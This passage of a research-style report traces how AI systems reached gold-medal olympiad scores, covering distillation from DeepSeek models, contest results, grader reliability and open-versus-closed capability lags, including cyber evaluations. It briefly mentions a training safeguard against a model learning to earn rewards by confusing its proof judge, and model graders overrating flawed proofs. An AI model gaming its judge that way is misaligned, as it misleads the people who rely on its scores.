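In this last stage, the group also had SU-01 repair one of its own failed proofs in about a fifth of the training prompts. When exactly one of eight attempts at a problem succeeded, the system stored the successful proof and trained on it again later, to make more use of rare successes. It also replaced garbled or heavily repetitive responses before they reached the judge, in case the model learned to earn rewards by confusing the judge.

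The scores after each stage suggest what each one contributed. The proof scores come from IMO-ProofBench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader.

| Stage | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After imitating DeepSeek | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| After rewards for answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After rewards for proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
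| With a scaffold | Not tested | 91.0% | 49.5% |

Imitation made the model worse at finding answers but much better at writing proofs. More surprisingly, rewards for correct answers then raised its score on the basic proofs by 19 points. Final-answer rewards seem to help with proofs once a model has learned to write them. On the advanced problems, the proof judge produced the largest gain from training, which fits DeepSeek's argument. The stages ran only in this order, so it is unclear how much the judge would have achieved by itself.

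SU-01 scored slightly higher overall than its teacher, Speciale, on this benchmark, 57.6% to 56.0% in single attempts. It still trailed on research-style science questions, 11.7% to 15.0%, so it had caught up only in a narrow field.

Li and colleagues then tested the model on two olympiads. They used Huang and Yang's procedure as the scaffold, with up to ten runs per problem and up to 30 rounds of correction per run.

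| Contest | Mode | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Direct | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| IMO 2025 | Scaffold | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | Direct | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| USAMO 2026 | Scaffold | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |

The direct scores are enough for bronze in both contests. With the scaffold, SU-01 just reached the gold threshold at the IMO and scored 35 at the USAMO, ten points above the gold threshold. The best of the 340 students at the USAMO also scored 35, and the median student scored 6. Three gold medallists marked the proofs produced with the scaffold, and the lowest of their three marks counted. A model marked the direct attempts, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the final score.

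The USAMO result is better evidence of ability than the IMO one. Speciale and DeepSeekMath-V2 came out months before the March 2026 exam, so neither could have passed on the exam's solutions. SU-01's training problems came partly from websites that cover the USAMO, but Li and colleagues say they removed contaminated problems before training. By contrast, Speciale came out well after the 2025 IMO solutions and may have been trained on them.

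A small model still needs a lot of computation at test time to reach a gold-medal score. On the USAMO problems, SU-01's first drafts had a median length of 106,000 tokens, its revisions 83,000 and its checks 29,000. A draft, one revision and one check take more than 200,000 tokens, and a problem that used all its runs and rounds could take over 30 million.

SU-01 is strong when it can turn a problem into algebra. It solved a USAMO geometry problem with complex numbers, where most students would look for angles and extra lines. The two failures were both on problems that depend on keeping track of a structure that does not reduce to a calculation. Its solution to Problem 6 of the IMO relied on the false assumption that the columns of a grid could be rearranged without changing the problem, and its solution to Problem 2 of the USAMO left gaps in an argument about a strategy.

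Training SU-01 took little compute by the standards of the field. The imitation stage ran on 8 chips and reinforcement learning on 64, with another 32 to run the judge. These figures leave out the compute DeepSeek had used to train the teacher and the judge, which together supplied most of what SU-01 learned about proofs.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2, QED-Nano and Nomos 1

An NVIDIA model had reached the same IMO score two months earlier. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this general-purpose model, which also has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active. Its teacher for proofs was again DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which generated 816,000 examples of writing and checking proofs from 98,000 Art of Problem Solving problems.

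The model then went through many stages of reinforcement learning, for following instructions, using tools, programming and so on, but none of them rewarded proofs. One stage restored skills that other stages had weakened, and its mathematics teacher was the version of the model saved after imitation. The model's olympiad ability therefore seems to have come almost entirely from distillation. At test time NVIDIA also used DeepSeek's search method, with 128 initial proofs per problem instead of 64.

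The reported score on the 2025 IMO was 35, again achieved after the contest. One of the report's listed authors, a 2015 IMO gold medallist, marked four of the five solved problems. A language model marked Problem 2 because the proof used so much coordinate algebra that a person would struggle to check every step. If that proof earned no points, the score would be 28, enough for silver.

A result from a still smaller model gives some reason to worry about that mark. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model of only 4 billion parameters, which also used long calculations on Problem 2. A model grader rated the proof highly, but an experienced human evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps, and judged it incorrect. This was the only large disagreement between the two graders in the sample, and it does not show that NVIDIA's proof was wrong. SU-01 also used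 coordinates on this problem, and all three of its human markers gave it full marks.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Hugging Face, ETH Zurich and Numina built QED-Nano from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba. They first trained it on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones, since even those might teach it something about how to write. They then used reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, marked the attempts.

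Imitation led the student model to write excessively long answers. The examples were at most 45,000 tokens long, but the student often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when its proof was failing. It copied the look of a long argument and repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Reinforcement learning reduced this problem. The group also trained the model to work in short sessions, each starting from a summary of the last, and this helped it make better use of extra time in a test.

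Qu and colleagues report benchmark scores but no contest total. On IMO-ProofBench, the starting model scored 20.4%. Imitation raised this to 39.5%, and reinforcement learning added only half a point there but 12 points on another proof benchmark. A scaffold then raised QED-Nano's score to 56.9%, close to the 57.9% that Qu and colleagues measured for DeepSeekMath-V2 without one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains that the model writes a pool of proofs, repeatedly merges random groups of them into new ones, and picks a winner by comparing proofs in pairs. The scaffold uses roughly two million tokens per problem, about 22 times as many as a single attempt.

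The American developer Nous Research released the weights of Nomos 1, a small model with 30 billion parameters, but did not publish a detailed training recipe. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Nomos 1 scored 40.3% on IMO-ProofBench, about the same as QED-Nano without a scaffold, and 28.3% on the other proof benchmark, where QED-Nano scored 44.9%. Nomos 1's proofs were shorter and more elegant, but this made mistakes harder to find.

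The scores in these reports are hard to compare because each group chose its own grader. NVIDIA used Speciale, which was also the teacher for its own model. When Yang and colleagues first tried Speciale on DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the advanced set, it gave the proofs 73.8%, while human experts had given them 61.9%. Yang and colleagues then changed the rule so that a proof scored zero if any of its 64 gradings was zero, which lowered the score to 57.7%. The 2025 IMO scores of Nemotron-Cascade 2 and SU-01 also came at least eight months after the contest. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes NVIDIA's later entry in the 2026 contest, a system with a published recipe.

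### How the ability travelled

The table shows where the main training components came from for each model whose training method is known. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reused the DeepSeekMath-V2 data, and all five models used problems from Art of Problem Solving.

| Model | Starting model | Teacher for proofs | Judge of proofs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek's own | No outside model reported | Its own verifier, trained on experts' scores |
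| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek's own | DeepSeek's specialist models | DeepSeekMath-V2's reward method |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | NVIDIA's own | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | None |
| SU-01 | P1-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
| QED-Nano | Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking | DeepSeekMath-V2 | OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with marking schemes by Google's Gemini 3 Pro |

Developers could get problem sets without help from OpenAI or Google, because students and teachers had posted the problems over many years and other groups had already turned them into public datasets. DeepSeek collected its own problems, while QED-Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 used existing collections.

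**Starting models** also came from developers other than the two leaders. NVIDIA and DeepSeek built their own, and the smaller groups used models that others had released, which saved these groups the most expensive part of training.

Distillation improved the small models more than any other method, and the teacher model for proofs always came from DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google had kept their gold-medal models private, but NVIDIA used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to write 676,000 examples for short-answer mathematics and many more for science and programming.

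SU-01 used DeepSeek's verifier to judge proofs and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B only to check whether two final answers were equivalent. QED-Nano depended much more on the leading developers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote its marking schemes, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B applied them. Neither company had to cooperate, because any paying customer could use Gemini 3 Pro and anyone could download GPT-OSS-20B. SU-01's success suggests that a group could also have managed with DeepSeek's judge alone, though nobody tried this with a model as small as QED-Nano.

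NVIDIA and the groups behind SU-01 and QED-Nano all tested their models on IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark that Google DeepMind had published with a prompt for automatic grading. DeepSeek also reported scores on it. Li and colleagues say the wider collection that includes it helped guide their work. Without the benchmark, each group would have needed its own set of unfamiliar proof problems and experts to mark the answers.

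The leaders' example mattered to DeepSeek, by its own account. The company called Google's gold medal an "existence proof" that language models could verify complex proofs. It also cited Huang and Yang's result as a sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro could already check some of its own work. DeepSeek imitated Google only in the weak sense of pursuing a goal that Google had shown was attainable. It still had to work out the verifier, the meta-verifier and the reward without a description of Google's, and its work on verifiers may have begun before July. Since DeepSeek has not released its training data, outsiders can't rule out that the data included some text from rival models.

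DeepSeek explained its reward formula in enough detail for others to copy, but none of the three small models with known training recipes used it. Qu and colleagues say that DeepSeek's method is expensive and difficult to reproduce, because the company did not release its training data or reward models and needed human judgments at several stages. They built a simpler reward from marking schemes. SU-01 used the released weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 as a judge, and NVIDIA copied DeepSeek's search procedure and trained on Speciale's proofs.

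DeepSeekMath-V2's weights contributed more to other groups' work than its published training method did. If DeepSeek had released only its report, those groups would have needed another teacher model. Among the other open models that Qu and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-120B was the strongest, scoring 43.1% on IMO-ProofBench compared with 57.9% for DeepSeekMath-V2.

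## The 2026 olympiad as a fresh test

The developers that followed got most of their reported 2025 IMO scores after the contest, so their models may have been trained on the solutions. The July 2026 IMO provided six new problems.

Students sat the two papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) had compiled solutions by 17 July, so the problems were strictly fresh for only a day or two. Later tests of models trained before July can still be informative if nobody tuned the scaffold to these problems and the models had no web access.

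### The students' scores

MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) reports 666 contestants from 117 teams, both records. Fifty-five contestants won gold, and seven had perfect scores. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the medal thresholds as 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze.

The gold threshold was 29 points, six lower than in 2025 and one more than four complete solutions earn. Kevin Wai of the British team won gold with exactly 29, scoring 7, 7, 0, 7, 7 and 1.

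The 2026 paper also separated contestants better than the 2025 one, on which systems of very different strength could all score 35. According to Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, the median student in 2026 earned full marks on Problems 1 and 4, two points on Problem 5, one on Problem 2 and none on Problems 3 and 6. All six British students solved Problems 1 and 4, but only one, who had a perfect score, solved Problem 3 or Problem 6. A system could therefore reach gold in 2026 and still fail two hard problems.

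Gold medals are a poor way to compare results from the two years. A system with 30 points in 2026 gets the same medal as one with 35 in 2025, but it solved one fewer problem, and the 2026 paper had more hard problems.

### NVIDIA's officially graded entry

The grading of AI entries in 2025 was improvised. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to assess scripts on the spot, and says there were no formal rules for AI participation. In 2026 NVIDIA took part officially. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, the IMO's graders marked all of NVIDIA's proofs and gave them 30 points, one above the gold threshold.

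That account comes from NVIDIA, but it is easier to trust than most because it includes two marks of 1 out of 7 that contradict the company's own verifier, and because NVIDIA has published the proofs.

The entry used three versions of one language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them per token. The first was the publicly released model. NVIDIA made the second by training that model to imitate examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs, and the third by reinforcement learning. The system worked in natural language from the organisers' problem statements, without Lean, tools or internet access.

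For each problem, the three versions first wrote 384 proofs, 16 from each version under each of eight prompts. For example, one prompt asked for lemmas first, and another asked the model to search for counterexamples. The two specially trained versions then each checked every proof eight times, scoring it 0, 0.5 or 1. The system accepted a proof only if it scored 1 on all 16 checks.

If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best so far, attached up to eight criticisms to each, and had each of the three versions write four revisions of every proof. Each round produced up to 192 new proofs, and there were at most eight rounds. Finally, all three versions marked the remaining candidates on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, 16 times each, and the system submitted the candidate with the highest average.

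The table shows the official marks and the computation NVIDIA used during the contest. One GPU-hour is an hour of work by one NVIDIA GB200 chip.

| Problem | Points | Round that produced the submitted proof | GPU-hours until that proof | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 77 | 534 |
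| 6 | 1 | 2 | 613 | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The system used 4,785 GPU-hours over the nine hours of the two sessions, an average of more than 500 chips at once. Much of this work was unnecessary. The four proofs that earned full marks were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their session, and the other two within 100 minutes. The system then searched for nearly three more hours on Problems 3 and 6 without finding anything it rated higher.

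NVIDIA let the search continue after the contest. After almost eight and a half hours, it found a better proof of Problem 6, but it never improved on Problem 3. Independent mathematicians gave the new proof 4 points. They did not have the official marking scheme, so the resulting total of 33 is unofficial.

So more computing time helped a little on one hard problem and not at all on the other. NVIDIA's experiments on 30 practice problems suggest that variety helps more. Doubling one trained version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the total score from 135 to 139, out of a possible 210. Adding 64 attempts by the other trained version instead, which used about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159, because each version could solve problems that the other could not.

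### A blind spot that several models shared

At the end of the contest, NVIDIA's verifier put the total at roughly 32 points, compared with the official score of 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the verifier overscored proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

NVIDIA later had a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same proofs, and the jury also scored them at about 32. These models come from three other companies, so the error was not limited to Nemotron. Adding a grader from a second company protects less against grading errors if the models tend to miss the same flaws.

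The models agreed with the official graders on the four solved problems, and an error of two points out of 42 is small. But NVIDIA cleared the gold threshold by only one point. If another system deserved 28 and its graders made the same error, its developer would announce a gold medal.

The verifier overrated these proofs even though NVIDIA had made it very strict. In a test on 300 proofs from the practice problems, with the three-company jury deciding which were correct, requiring 16 perfect checks let through only 1.1% of the wrong proofs. Requiring only 14 would have let through 17%. The 16-check rule also rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs, which NVIDIA accepted because, as in Dang and colleagues' scaffold, a wrong rejection only delays the search.

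One of the 25 practice proofs that passed all 16 checks was worthless. It assumed that permuting the columns of an arrangement would not change the problem, the same kind of mistake SU-01 made on Problem 6 of 2025. All three versions of Nemotron gave this proof full marks every time.

### What NVIDIA owed to DeepSeek

NVIDIA started with its own model, but much of the data for the model's further training in proofs came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write proofs for nearly 16,000 hard problems from Art of Problem Solving, with up to three rounds of revision. After filtering, the training set had 414,890 examples. More than half were checks of proofs, and only about one in seven was a first attempt at a proof.

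For reinforcement learning, NVIDIA kept 9,597 problems that Nemotron had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, to avoid problems that were too easy or too hard. It used DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to judge which attempts had succeeded. The reward largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2's, but NVIDIA dropped the part for honest self-assessment and rewarded only proof quality. NVIDIA also modelled its search on DeepSeek's.

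This counts as imitation under the definition used here, and NVIDIA says so openly. NVIDIA imitated a follower, a company that had released its model weights and that supplied the teacher, the judge and the reward. OpenAI's and Google's private models had provided an example to aim at in 2025.

Few groups could repeat the training, which used 512 GB200 chips for imitation and 1,088 for reinforcement learning, including those that ran the judge. But NVIDIA has released both trained versions, along with the training data, the code and the submitted proofs. Google released the proofs from its officially graded 2025 result without the weights, data or code. A developer that wants gold-level performance can now download a system whose marks came from the contest's own graders, though running it at contest scale still takes a small data centre.

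### Perfect scores from Huawei and Xiaohongshu

Two Chinese companies claimed to have done better than NVIDIA. Huawei said on 22 July that its system Celia had solved all six problems. Xiaohongshu, whose social media app is known in English as RedNote, claimed the same for its model dots-note-3.0. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, says that technology firms received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the organisers graded the solutions.

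Xiaohongshu also said that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official process. Jurnalul (2026), a Romanian newspaper, reports that both companies' results were officially graded. Neither Jurnalul nor The Straits Times, which attributes the scores to the companies, quotes the organisers. NVIDIA's entry makes the claims more believable because it shows that the IMO graded AI solutions in 2026. But the two press releases do not settle the matter, which would take a statement from the organisers or the proofs with their marks.

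If the scores are right, they show a wider spread than NVIDIA's result, because Xiaohongshu had never entered before and its main business is a social network. Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) adds that dots-note-3.0 was still in beta and was the lightest of three models in its family. The company promised to release the model openly "in the near future". Outsiders could then at least test whether it can solve problems this hard, although the 2026 solutions would be public by then.

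The press coverage does not show how either company trained its system or how much computation it used. It also leaves unclear whether the companies developed their methods in parallel with others or learned from models such as DeepSeek's.

The Straits Times names no official entry from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the two leaders of 2025. It mentions an OpenAI model, but only in a private test.

### Deedy Das's test

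Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to leading models himself. According to The Straits Times, he wrote on LinkedIn that four had scored 42 out of 42: one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Axiom, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. He concluded that the frontier of AI had "officially moved well past IMO math".

The word "officially" is misplaced. Jurnalul reports that agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the solutions. If so, Claude-based agents graded a Claude solution, and MathArena had already found that models can grade their own proofs too generously. In NVIDIA's experience, models from three companies also gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, the two problems that separate a perfect score from an ordinary gold.

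Axiom's score depends less on the grader because its system, AxiomProver, writes proofs in Lean. Axiom has released its Lean versions of the six problems, so other groups can check them, and at least one group has since used them for its own test.

### Gold for twelve cents

Cline ran a larger private comparison and published the results by problem. It gave eight models the problem statements and a tool for submitting a solution, but no web access. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements.

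| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
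| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

Six of the eight models passed the gold threshold, and the cheapest of them scored 30 points for 12 cents. That figure is misleading when compared with the 4,785 GPU-hours NVIDIA used for the same score.

Each total adds up the model's best score on each problem across several attempts, so the model may never have scored that high in one sitting. The price covers only the best run. Cline also fixed bugs in its own software between attempts, which was fair to the models but gave them more tries.

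Partial credit is the bigger problem. The three models with 30 points each solved only three problems completely, for 21 points, and got the other nine for unfinished work on Problems 2, 3 and 6. IMO graders are often strict with unfinished work. Models from four companies judged NVIDIA's proofs of Problems 3 and 6 to be better than that, but the proofs earned one point each. If an official grader had given DeepSeek V4 Flash one point for each of its three incomplete solutions, it would have had 24 points and a silver medal. NVIDIA also scored 30 points, but 28 of them came from four complete solutions.

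Timing matters less here because Cline checked the records of the runs for signs of web browsing and argues that the problems were too new to be in the models' training data. Its graders still seem to have worked at least a week after solutions were available, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July.

The results at the top of the table are also more secure than those in the middle. A score of 41 or 42 would still earn gold if a stricter grader took off several points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score agrees with what other groups found.

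### One model, several scores

Kimi K3 scored 35 points in Cline's test and 42 in Das's. Some of that difference may come from the graders, but the scaffold can matter as much. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the 2026 problems. They ran each model in its provider's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, a scaffold their company had built.

AutoFyn works in rounds, each starting with an empty conversation. The model's only record of earlier rounds is what they wrote to disk, including which approaches failed. This keeps the text it has to read short and prevents a mistake in one conversation from shaping everything that follows. Within a round, separate agents explore approaches, plan, write proofs and review them.

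The checks can show that a proof is wrong, but not that it is right. If the proof claims that a quantity never exceeds a bound, AutoFyn searches small cases for a counterexample. If the proof contains a calculation, an algebra program checks it for discrepancies.

With this scaffold, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 rose from an average of 20.7 points, close to the 21 that Cline's graders gave it, to 32.0, which would have won gold. Every model that was not already near the maximum improved. Three former medallists reviewed the grades, which makes them more reliable than Cline's. However, the company was testing its own product and published in September, long after the solutions had appeared.

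*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol have also each proved all six problems in Lean. In its scaffold, agents solve, review and verify over many sessions while building a shared wiki. Six Lean proofs are harder to dispute than 42 points from a model grader. But the agents started from Axiom's formal statements, which probably include the answers, and the paper appeared in October, after the olympiad.

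Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a still bolder claim in *Magenta*. They report that K2-Horizon-7B, a model with only 7 billion parameters, solved all six problems as part of a scaffold that needs only the exam question in ordinary language. The small model proposes a solution, and a second model translates the problem and the proposed answer into Lean. A judge rejects translations that change the problem, and another model writes the formal proof. When a proof fails, the judge decides whether the Lean code or the mathematics is at fault. The small model has to rework its solution only if the fault is in the mathematics.

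Leang and colleagues call K2-Horizon-7B the smallest reasoner reported to have solved the whole paper, but only the part that proposes solutions is that small. The translator has 32 billion parameters, and the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion and had already scored 30 in Cline's test. Because this stronger model decides when the small one must start again, it may be contributing some of the mathematics. A model and one former medallist graded the result, which again came after the olympiad. Every component is open-weight, so no leading developer had to grant access.

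Taken at face value, these tests suggest that nearly every serious entrant could achieve a gold-medal score by the summer of 2026. Scores still varied widely, from NVIDIA's official 30 to the perfect scores that two companies claim, and from 16 to 42 among publicly available models run in the same software. Much of that range comes from two problems. In Hasan and colleagues' study, the models below the frontier attempted the exam 18 times with various scaffolds and never solved Problem 3.

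## How long the leads lasted

The table lists the main olympiad claims and the number of days from OpenAI's announcement on 19 July 2025 to each one. Each claim is dated by its announcement, except NVIDIA's official 2026 entry, which is dated by the second day of the exam. A range of days means only the month is certain. A solution accepted by Lean or a geometry engine counts as seven points.

| Date | Developer and system | IMO | Points | Grader | Fresh? | Days |
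|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2025 | OpenAI, experimental model | 2025 | 35 | Three former medallists | Yes | 0 |
| 21 July 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 | IMO coordinators | Yes | 2 |
| 23 July 2025 | ByteDance, Seed-Prover | 2025 | 30, later 35 | IMO for the 30 points, Lean for the late proof | Yes for the 30 points | 4 |
| 28 July 2025 | Harmonic, Aristotle | 2025 | 35 | Lean and a geometry engine | Probably | 9 |
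| July 2025 | Huang and Yang's scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 35 | No independent grader | No | 12 at most |
| 27 November 2025 | DeepSeek, DeepSeekMath-V2 | 2025 | 35 | Unnamed experts | No | 131 |
| 24 December 2025 | ByteDance, Seed-Prover 1.5 | 2025 | 35 | Lean and a geometry engine | No | 158 |
| March 2026 | NVIDIA, Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2025 | 35 | One former medallist and a language model | No | 225–255 |
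| May 2026 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and universities, SU-01 | 2025 | 35 | Three gold medallists | No | 286–316 |
| 16 July 2026 | NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 30 | IMO graders | Yes | 362 |
| 22 July 2026 | Huawei, Celia | 2026 | 42 | IMO graders, according to press reports | Probably | 368 |
| July 2026 | Xiaohongshu, dots-note-3.0 | 2026 | 42 | IMO graders, according to the company | Probably | 362–377 |
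| After Cline's test in July 2026 or later | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 41 | Language models | No | 370 or more |
| Same test | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | 2026 | 35 | Language models | No | 370 or more |

OpenAI's lead lasted two days. By the end of July 2025, three more developers and a pair of researchers using a commercially available model had each claimed five solutions. DeepSeek, the next newcomer, followed in late November.

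Developers worked in parallel on the July results, so the lags between those results provide almost no evidence of how fast a follower can catch up. DeepSeek's lag of 131 days is better evidence, though some of its work may also have begun before July.

### Stricter standards, longer lags

The lag is two days only if any announced score counts. If only scores from the IMO's own graders count, the leader changes to Google, whose score came on 21 July 2025. The next officially graded gold scores came 360 days later, at the 2026 contest. OpenAI has no known official score from either year, so by this standard it would trail Google by more than a year, which clearly does not reflect what its models could do.

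The 360 days mostly reflect the IMO's yearly schedule. The Putnam exam of 6 December 2025, where DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale earned its officially graded 86%, gives a tighter bound because it took place 138 days after Google's announcement.

If only models with downloadable weights count, the lag was 131 days, from OpenAI's announcement to DeepSeekMath-V2. DeepSeek's score came after the olympiad, when solutions could have leaked into the training data, which would normally be a reason to distrust the date. But released weights don't change, so anyone can test them on problems written after training ended. DeepSeek released Speciale, a closely related model, days before the Putnam exam, and its result there makes it hard to explain the November claim by leaked solutions alone. DeepSeek's lag is between four and five months by either the olympiad problems or the Putnam.

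The choice of which result to count matters more for NVIDIA. It claimed 35 points on the 2025 problems for its March model, about eight months after July 2025, but didn't have an officially graded score on new problems until twelve months after. These dates don't show how much of the difference was progress and how much was waiting for the next contest.

### Open-weight models on broader measures

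Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of three months since January 2023. Its later estimate of four months covers January to May 2026 (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, May 2026).

For each day in those five months, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To judge this, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of the samples, it counted as having caught up. This test is generous, because a model can pass while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher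 score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The choice of rule affects the result for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind if the higher score decides. But the uncertainty ranges, 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, mostly overlap, and under the 5% rule the two models probably count as level.

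Epoch AI also measured the capability gap, at about seven points in October and eight in May. These figures are poor evidence that the gap grew, because the scale seems to have changed between the two reports. In October, Epoch AI compared seven points to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the May data those two models are less than three points apart.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading companies do not release everything they have. OpenAI's gold-medal model of July 2025 was one such model. Such an index measures a lead only from the time a comparable model becomes available for testing, which can make a follower look closer than it is.

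Another estimate, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), uses the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis to find, for each open model, the earliest date on which a closed model had reached the same score. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. This method measures the lag only on the day an open model appears, while Epoch AI's daily average also includes the weeks afterwards, when closed models keep improving, so the two methods would give different answers even if they used the same scores.

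The same comparison shows that a short lag in time can still mean a large gap in score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

### A longer lag in cyberattacks

Open models have generally been further behind at breaking into computer systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with earlier closed models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer attacks against simulated networks.

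On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The main network test has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months.

That range describes the best open model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on the network test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in cyber skills. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it plans poorly over the long term, even when it has the cyber skills it needs.

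AISI's earlier cyber tests, on open models released from January to September 2025, had found a lag of six to ten months. Open models were catching up on those tests but had fallen slightly further behind on Epoch AI's general index. These findings need not conflict, since AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other skills.

But a later estimate for cyber skills also disagrees with AISI's trend. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October 2026. AISI had tested its predecessor. The difference may come partly from the tests. It may also come from the unusually large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. AISI had warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would match those advances.

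CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. This fits AISI's estimate, since the leading models had just improved a lot.

Most of these estimates fall between three and seven months, as does DeepSeek's 131 days (4.3 months). DeepSeek's figure is close to Epoch AI's average of four months partly by luck, since that average would have been six months under the stricter rule.

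### Turnover among the leaders

The top place on Epoch AI's index changed hands much faster than open models caught up. Epoch AI counted 17 changes from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

According to Epoch AI's May data, Google took the lead from OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and lost it to GPT-5.2 after 23 days. Google regained the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and lost it to GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later.

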